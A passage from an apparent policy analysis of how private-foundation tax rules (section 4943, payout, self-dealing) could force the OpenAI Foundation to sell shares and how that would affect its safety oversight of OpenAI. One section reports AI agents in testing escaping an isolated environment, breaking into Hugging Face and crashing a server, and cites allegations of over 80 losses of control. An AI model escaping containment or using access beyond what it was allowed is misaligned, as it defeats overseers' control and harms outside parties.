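| The other common shareholders, after the Foundation swaps its shares for nonvoting ones | 0% | No common stock |
| The Foundation appoints one of seven directors, and the other common shareholders elect six | 14.3% | No common stock, if its own shares have no vote |

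The Foundation could therefore keep its entire financial stake, and possibly one board seat, if it gave up the rest of its control. It could not keep a board majority in any case.

The Foundation also could not transfer the Class N share to a friendly organization with instructions about whom to appoint, because the IRS would still treat the Foundation as the owner. The new owner would have to be free to choose directors the Foundation disliked.

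The agreement with California lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up Class N stock, but the decision would have to fit the board's duty to the charity's mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that removing the nonprofit's control would breach the duty owed to its beneficiaries. That argument is much weaker if federal tax law penalizes keeping control, though an attorney general could still insist that the Foundation find a new owner committed to the same mission.

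### The value of a Class N share

The tax on excess holdings depends on their value, so it could be very large or almost nothing for a share that carries total control but little claim on profits. The regulation uses the estate tax's valuation rules, which define value as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on.

The Foundation could argue that its Class N stock has a low value. The published terms don't give a Class N holder any share of the profits apart from what its common stock provides. The directors a Class N holder appoints must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, which makes control less useful to someone who wants to make money.

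The IRS could reply that buyers pay a great deal for control. In February 2025, Elon Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit, when its proposed stake in the restructured company was reportedly worth about $30 billion. The difference of about $67 billion might be the price of control. That estimate is very weak evidence and probably too high, because OpenAI called the bid a sham and the deal that would set the nonprofit's stake was still under negotiation. But it suggests that the right to appoint OpenAI's board has some value.

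The next table shows the taxes at three possible values. The middle one assumes that control is worth 1 percent of OpenAI Group's value at the end of 2025.

| Value of the Class N share | Excess (80%) | Initial tax per year | Additional tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $800,000 | $80,000 | $1.6 million |
| $5.4 billion | $4.3 billion | $431 million | $8.6 billion |
| $67.4 billion | $53.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $107.8 billion |

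At the lowest value, the Foundation could easily afford both taxes. But it couldn't simply pay them to keep control, because a private foundation's governing terms must forbid excess business holdings. A director who voted to keep the share and pay the tax would break those terms, and an attorney general could sue.

### Building AI as a functionally related business

The Foundation could keep both its control and its shares if OpenAI Group were a functionally related business, and the Foundation has a serious argument that it is. The company and the Foundation share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its charter also states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to address AGI's impact on society effectively. On this view,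 building AI is part of the charity's work, much as publishing an educational magazine can be. OpenAI's lawyers also point to the free version of ChatGPT as a way to spread AI's benefits.

"The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business," a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article whose abstract Jones quotes, supports part of this argument. It distinguishes companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls so that the business follows its mission. It treats OpenAI as an example of the danger that outside investors will undermine a company's social mission. A brewery that funds cancer research belongs in the first group, while OpenAI could plausibly belong in the second.

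Not For Private Gain replies that "building AGI is not its mission." Ensuring that AGI benefits everyone could require OpenAI to build it or to stop building it. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Because the mission might require OpenAI to abandon the business, it is harder to describe the business as the mission itself.

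This reply is strong but not conclusive, because the business only has to be substantially related to the charity's purpose. For example, a hospital's purpose is to make people healthy, and running an operating theater is related to that purpose even though surgeons sometimes shouldn't operate.

OpenAI's commercial business is a bigger problem. EconoTimes reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026. Much of what OpenAI sells is similar to what Google and Anthropic, which no charity controls, sell to the same customers. The IRS could accept that safety research and free access serve the mission and still find that selling software to companies is an ordinary business. The IRS doesn't usually split a business into parts, so it would have to decide which description fits the company as a whole.

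The recapitalization has also made the defense harder. Investors in the old company accepted a cap on their returns and a warning that the mission came before profit. The caps are gone, and the mission now has absolute priority only in safety and security decisions. In other decisions, the directors have to balance it against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects.

The Foundation's chance of winning on this point is probably below even, but not negligible. If it won, it could keep all its stock and its right to appoint the board. Its required annual payout would also largely disappear, because a foundation doesn't have to count a functionally related business among its investment assets.

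### Other exceptions

The common stock probably wouldn't qualify as a program-related investment, because profit can't be a significant purpose of such an investment. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. The Foundation can reply that it helped create the company for charitable reasons and that a program-related investment can turn out to be very profitable. That argument would have been stronger in 2019, when the nonprofit set up a capped-profit subsidiary, than after it exchanged its old interest for ordinary stock.

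The Foundation could argue more narrowly that only the Class N share is a program-related investment. The share seems to produce no income, and the Foundation holds it to advance its mission. If the IRS agreed, the share's votes would fall outside section 4943, and the Foundation wouldn't have to sell anything, because its common stock doesn't elect directors.

The IRS would have good reason to resist this argument, because it would let any foundation put all of a company's votes into a share without dividends, hold the valuable stock separately, and call its control charitable. That would defeat much of the purpose of section 4943. The IRS could also treat the Foundation's two kinds of stock as a single investment, since the Foundation received them in one transaction. The argument fits the wording surprisingly well, but a cautious board wouldn't rely on it without a ruling.

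To use the 35 percent rule, the Foundation would have to show that an unrelated person has effective control of OpenAI Group, but it has told two attorneys general that it controls the company itself.

According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, "the reality of control" is decisive, not its form. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. The Foundation might cite this as some evidence that the employees had the real power, but one successful revolt doesn't show that they ordinarily direct the company. Evidence that Altman was in control wouldn't help the Foundation, because he is one of its directors and therefore an insider. Nor could the Foundation point to Microsoft, because OpenAI's lawyers have denied that Microsoft ever controlled the company.

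The rule would be more useful after the Foundation gave up the Class N share. If an unrelated organization then appointed the board, the Foundation could keep its 26 percent as long as insiders held no more than 9 percent, even if the IRS counted common stock as voting stock.

**Section 4943(g)**, the exception written for Newman's Own, requires a foundation to own all of a company's voting stock. The Foundation could argue that its Class N share meets this condition if only votes for directors count, although the other shareholders can vote to remove directors. The exception also requires a majority of the Foundation's directors to be independent of the company, but after the recapitalization seven of the eight were on both boards. The Foundation could fix that by changing its directors. OpenAI Group would also have to pay the Foundation an amount equal to all its net operating income, which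 the shareholders who own the other 74 percent would not accept.

### How long the Foundation would have

The Foundation would probably have five years to comply. That period applies when a change in a foundation's holdings, other than a purchase, puts it over the limit. Losing public charity status wouldn't change what the Foundation owns, so the law doesn't clearly cover this case.

The five-year period still fits better than the alternatives. The Foundation would not have exceeded the limit by buying shares, and Congress gave foundations five years because large holdings take time to sell. The IRS could argue instead for the 90-day rule, which covers some excess holdings that a foundation acquires without buying them. Ninety days would be very little time to sell shares in a company of OpenAI's size, especially before a listing. If the board expected the Foundation to fail the public support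 test, it should ask the IRS for a ruling in advance.

If the Foundation became a private foundation at the start of 2026, the earliest date its reported figures would allow, its five years to sell would end around the beginning of 2031. It could not count on the extra five years that Congress created after MacArthur's case, because that extension is for gifts and bequests, and the Foundation got its stock in an exchange. The grandfathering rules from 1969 and 2006 don't help either, because OpenAI didn't exist then. If Congress changed the law to cover large public charities, it might well include new transition rules, as it did in 1969 and 2006.

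### Section 4944 and the rights to further shares

Section 4944 would add much less pressure to sell, because the Foundation was a public charity when it received its stock in October 2025, and keeping the shares would not be a new investment.

If the Foundation swapped its common stock for nonvoting stock to satisfy section 4943, the IRS could treat the swap as a new $140.2 billion investment in a single company. If the IRS found that investment imprudent, the initial tax under section 4944 would be $14 billion a year. The Foundation could avoid this risk by arranging the swap as a type of corporate reorganization that section 4944 exempts.

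The Foundation's $26.8 billion of rights to further shares appear to be the warrant it received in the recapitalization. The warrant gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Warrants don't count as equity under section 4943, so the Foundation could keep this one even if it had to give up the Class N share.

The IRS closely examines purchases of warrants under section 4944, but the Foundation didn't buy this warrant while it was a private foundation. Using the warrant in 2040 could count as a new investment if the Foundation had to pay for the shares. That investment would be hard to call imprudent, because the shares would be worth more than the Foundation paid and it could sell them. If common shares carried votes by then, though, the new shares could put the Foundation over the section 4943 limit.

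### Selling shares to meet the payout

The annual payout requirement would force the Foundation to act much sooner than section 4943 would. A private foundation with $167 billion would have to distribute roughly 5 percent, or about $8.35 billion, for each year, and would have until the end of the following year to do so. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *New York Times*, says the Foundation recently approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and had paid hundreds of millions of that. The required payout would be more than five times the Foundation's rate of approvals, which works out to $1.5 billion a year.

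OpenAI Group is unlikely to pay large dividends soon, so most of the money for the payout would have to come from selling shares. The Foundation could also give shares directly to other charities, and those shares would count toward the payout at their market value. Selling shares or giving them away would reduce the Foundation's stake.

The effect on its ownership is easy to estimate. If the Foundation covered a payout of 5 percent of its common stock entirely from that stock, it would part with 5 percent of its shares each year, whatever they were worth. After five years it would have:

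*26 percent × 0.95⁵ = 20.1 percent*

The payout alone would therefore bring the stake almost exactly to the 20 percent limit by the end of a five-year deadline. Counting the share rights would speed this up, because the Foundation would have to distribute money based on an asset it couldn't yet sell. If the IRS measured votes by the common stock, a private foundation that met its payout every year might hardly need a separate sale to comply with section 4943. But if the Class N share carries the votes, the payout wouldn't help it comply.

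Selling would also trigger the 1.39 percent tax on investment income. If nearly all of an $8.35 billion sale were gain, the tax would be about $116 million. That is almost three times what the Foundation gave away in 2025, but a small part of the proceeds.

### Who could buy the shares

The self-dealing rules would stop the Foundation from selling to its insiders, even at a fair price. Altman and the other Foundation directors, for example, could not buy the shares, but ordinary employees and outside investors could.

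It is harder to tell whether Musk is an insider. OpenAI's lawyers say he made "indirect donations" in its early years. If the IRS treated him as the donor and the gifts were large enough, he would be a substantial contributor, and a sale to him or to a company he controlled would be self-dealing. If the legal donor was another charity, he might not be an insider.

Microsoft could probably buy shares as long as it did not become an insider. But a large cash gift from OpenAI Group to the Foundation could make Microsoft an insider if OpenAI Group's common stock counted as voting stock. The Foundation would then lose one of the few buyers that could afford a very large block. The gift would also make OpenAI Group an insider, so it could buy back the Foundation's shares only by making the same offer to everyone who owned that stock.

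A public listing would ease most of these problems, because the Foundation could sell to many unrelated investors. But the $32.4 billion excess in the simplest calculation is more than half of the $60 billion that OpenAI hopes to raise in its offering, and selling that much at once could push the share price down. The market would more easily absorb sales to fund the $8.35 billion annual payout.

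## How a sale would change oversight of OpenAI

The effect of a sale on oversight depends mainly on which stock the OpenAI Foundation sells. The Foundation could sell all its common stock and still choose OpenAI Group's directors. If it gave up its Class N stock instead, it would keep its wealth but lose most of its say over how the company handles dangerous models.

### How the Foundation oversees safety

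The Foundation oversees safety mainly through its board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement also calls for a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. As Not For Private Gain pointed out after the restructuring, this duty doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. It is also unclear which decisions count as "safety and security," because the committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

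The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Testifying in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee's requests for information had delayed other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in its September review of OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements.

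This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But neither the length of the delays nor the reasons for them are public, so it is hard to tell how much they cost OpenAI. The company might object more to a delay that cost it billions of dollars.

The power to halt releases is also of little use if a model causes harm before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7 the company resumed the tests. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have stepped in. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings.

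On paper, the Foundation has good access to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same safety information as that board. The company must also give the Foundation the staff, research access and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The Foundation seems to have few people to use this access. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Board chair Bret Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

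California sued the Foundation and the company on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. If the allegations are right, the main weakness in July was that nobody stopped the tests despite the warnings, and selling shares would not fix that.

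### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they owe duties to shareholders as well as to the mission. The agreement with California therefore required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain's September review found that OpenAI had not yet named one. In July, OpenAI had instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

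The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, joined both on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts this as barely meeting the requirement. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board.

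The agreement's reference to a "current" Foundation director is slightly ambiguous. It could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case one of those directors should have left the company's board. More plausibly, it means someone in office at the deadline, because the requirement was meant to give the Foundation more independent directors, and a newcomer serves that purpose at least as well.

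Christiano seems willing to disagree with management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. But the other nine directors could outvote him and Kolter on the full board.

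The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. As of early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring, it does not appear to have published the first one. The agreement gives no exact date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year, though that would be a generous reading of "at least annually."

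### Four possible outcomes

The table compares what the Foundation would have in each case, using values from the end of 2025. It assumes the Foundation keeps its warrant for further shares.

| Outcome | Financial interest in OpenAI | Legal power | Information | Grant budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | $167 billion, including the warrant | Appoints the company's board and can halt releases | Full access under the agreement | Depends on dividends, gifts and borrowing |
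| Sells common stock, keeps Class N | $26.8 billion warrant | Same, but other shareholders can remove directors more easily | Full access | Can spend up to $140.2 billion over time |
| Loses Class N, keeps common stock | $167 billion | No longer appoints the board; the right to halt releases might survive | Might survive, but harder to enforce | About $8.35 billion a year required |
| Gives up both | $26.8 billion warrant | No appointments or shareholder vote; the right to halt releases might survive | Might survive, but harder to enforce | Up to $140.2 billion, with about $8.35 billion a year required |

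The required budgets are based on the assumption that the Foundation has become a private foundation. Only then could section 4943 force it to give up control.

Without a sale, the Foundation keeps its present powers but has very little money to spend compared with what it owns. It also has a large financial interest in every decision its safety committee makes. If the committee delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 5 percent, the Foundation's common stock would lose about $7 billion, seven times the $1 billion Taylor has discussed giving away in 2026.

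Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell its common stock at any time, keep its Class N shares, and still control the board. It would then lose nothing on common stock if it delayed a release, and would have far more money for grants.

This outcome could be worse if the Foundation kept only its warrant, because it would then have a financial reason to favor risky plans that might produce enormous growth. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so the tenfold rise the warrant requires would take its value to roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. The Foundation would lose money in a collapse if it owned common stock, but with only the warrant it would get nothing whether OpenAI collapsed or grew ninefold. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant rewards speed. To remove the conflict of interest, the Foundation would have to give up the warrant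 too, if its terms allow that.

Selling everything at once could also end the Foundation's control of OpenAI. If it invested $140.2 billion at 4 percent interest, it would earn about $5.6 billion a year and need about $2.8 billion a year of public support to pass the one-third test. It would very probably become a private foundation, and section 4943 would then apply to its Class N stock. The Foundation could avoid this by selling gradually and spending the money quickly. It could also give the shares to an independent grantmaking charity and keep only the job of overseeing OpenAI.

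If the Foundation lost its Class N stock but kept its common stock, it could no longer appoint directors or block changes to the company's mission, because the agreement grants those powers only while it holds Class N stock. Its wealth would then depend on a board that somebody else chose. The agreement's sections on the safety committee contain no such condition, so the committee's contract might survive. Section 4943 limits ownership, and a contractual right to review models isn't stock, so the Foundation could probably keep that right.

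That right would be weaker, however. If the new board ignored the committee, the Foundation would probably have to sue, and it couldn't replace the directors responsible. It also couldn't veto a charter change that removed the directors' duty to consider only the mission. The effect on oversight would depend heavily on who received the Class N stock. An independent charity with a strong safety staff might oversee OpenAI better than the present Foundation does, while shareholders would have more reason to put profit first.

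**If the Foundation gave up both**, it would become a very rich grantmaker, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did after selling Hughes Aircraft. It could pay for safety research and independent testing on a scale that no charity has attempted. But outside researchers can't stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and the company could refuse to let them examine its models.

More money for grants would help only if the Foundation spent it independently. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain said that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their partnerships from company funds. If the Foundation pays for things OpenAI would otherwise have bought, some of its grant budget subsidizes the company.

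### Would an overseer without shares do better?

The argument for selling is that shareholders don't bear all the harm a dangerous model could cause. Suppose a release would raise OpenAI's value by 5 percent but had a 2 percent chance of destroying the company:

*Expected value = 98 percent × 1.05 = 102.9 percent of the present value*

An owner who cared only about money would approve the release, and would still approve it at any chance of destruction below about 4.8 percent. Such an owner would not count harm to people outside the company. The directors' duty to the mission forbids them to reason this way about safety, but they would find that duty easier to follow if doing so didn't cost the charity billions of dollars.

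The opposite argument is that a sale would weaken oversight, because people watch a company more closely when they have something to lose. A Foundation with $140.2 billion at stake has a strong reason to find out about reckless testing, since a disaster could destroy its endowment. A board with no money in OpenAI might pay less attention or be too ready to block useful products. The Foundation can also use its common stock to vote against other shareholders' attempts to remove mission-minded directors.

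Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law also lets shareholders who own at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. Once OpenAI was listed, the Foundation could therefore sell almost all its common stock and still be able to sue.

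The argument that owners watch more closely is weaker for a charity than for an ordinary investor, because the Foundation's directors don't personally receive its profits. The directors' own interests may influence them more, and a sale by the Foundation wouldn't change those. *OpenAI Report Card* mentions OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares.

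Research on foundation-owned companies gives some support to separating the boards. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from its company, including how much their boards overlapped. Companies that were more separate from their foundations tended to perform better financially.

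This correlation could arise partly because successful companies find it easier to recruit separate boards. The study also measured financial performance, while the concern at OpenAI is whether the Foundation would accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Still, the study is evidence that a foundation can supervise a company well without sharing directors with it.

Klick and Sitkoff's event study of Hershey is less helpful here. Hershey's shares rose by about 25 percent on the news that its controlling charity might sell, which suggests that investors thought the charity's control lowered the company's value. A similar rise at OpenAI might mean that the Foundation had supervised the company badly, but it might also mean that the Foundation had been doing its job by holding back profitable but dangerous products.

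The case for selling some common stock is stronger than the case for selling all of it. If the Foundation sold half, the same 5 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $3.5 billion instead of $7 billion, and it would keep a large share of the votes. But a Foundation that owned no shares but had nine directors on the company's board would probably be less independent than one with many shares and a separate board.

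### What a public offering would change

OpenAI may list its shares in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its charter in ways that specifically harm the Class N holder, and California's attorney general would get advance notice.

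The greater danger is that the Foundation would agree to weaker rights. Investors might pay more for shares if a charity couldn't halt the company's releases, and nine of the 11 people deciding for the Foundation also have duties to the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first mission report that both the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the offering.

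Once OpenAI is listed, the Foundation could sell common stock much more easily, though probably not for about six months, because underwriters usually ask large shareholders to wait that long. Because the Foundation controls the company, federal securities rules would also limit its ordinary market sales in any three months to 1 percent of the outstanding shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, 1 percent would be $12.5 billion. A 5 percent payout on a 26 percent stake would be about $16 billion a year at that valuation, which the Foundation could raise in two quarters. It could sell more through a registered offering.

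The Foundation's knowledge of OpenAI's safety problems would make selling harder. If the committee was about to halt an important model, the Foundation couldn't legally sell shares before the public found out, unless it had adopted a trading plan before it had any such information. The plan would set the dates and amounts of its sales. It would also stop the board from timing safety decisions to get a better price.

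The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which represents more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the offering. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, say the letter urged the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each risk in its governance and how much that risk could cost investors. They want the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses this.

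One of those risks is that a court could order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the Foundation. Aguilar and Bracy argue that a court could do this because no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received a fair price for what it gave up in the restructuring. The transfer would benefit the Foundation but reduce other shareholders' percentage stakes.

The request for disclosure is convincing, because anyone buying OpenAI's shares should know that a charity can halt its products. The case for a pause is weaker if OpenAI discloses the risks fully, since the SEC's main job is to ensure investors have accurate information, not to decide whether a charity should control a company. Better disclosure would also help the public oversee OpenAI, whether or not the Foundation sold its shares.

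The Foundation could also lose shares without a sale. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake, but it has not made clear whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones. If all of it came from the Foundation's shares, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 percent to 21 percent, and it would get no money for grants. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, the stake would fall only to about 24.7 percent, and most of the dilution would fall on the other shareholders.

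### Proposals to change the rules

Congress could treat a public charity as a private foundation when most of its wealth is in one company. Aprill examines what private foundation status would mean for the OpenAI Foundation, but also raises concerns about some rules that apply to both private foundations and public charities. Reclassifying the Foundation would not address those concerns.

Congress could also apply the rules separately, since they would affect oversight in different ways.

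**An annual payout requirement** has the strongest case. Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation plans to spend less than 1 percent of its wealth in a year. The requirement would make the Foundation sell or give away common stock, but not its Class N stock. The main objection is that the common stock could be hard to sell before a public offering and might bring a poor price. Congress could address this by starting the requirement a year or two after listing.

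**The limit on business holdings** would be much riskier. It would address the old worry that insiders use a charity to keep control of a company, but it would probably take away the Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's board. Congress could exempt shares that carry voting rights but no share of profits, if the charity is independent of the company.

Section 4943(g), the exception for Newman's Own, already has such a condition. To meet it, the OpenAI Foundation would need at least six independent directors on a board of 11, and at most two of its current directors could qualify. Separate directors would know less about the company's daily work, but they could attend its board meetings as observers, as Kolter and Christiano can.

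The self-dealing rules would do less than critics might hope. A company counts as an insider only above the 35 percent threshold, so a director with a smaller stake in one of OpenAI's suppliers could have a serious conflict of interest without breaking the rules.

A change to section 4943 would also leave most of the AI industry unaffected. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also say they want AI to benefit humanity. No charity controls either company, so of the three, the change would affect only OpenAI. A law on safety oversight could cover them all.

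Some improvements don't require Congress. Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to hire an independent chief executive, and for OpenAI to publish the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority and disclose what staff and money the committee has. The agreement already lets the Foundation's board insist on the resources it reasonably needs, so the board could give the committee its own staff without selling any shares.
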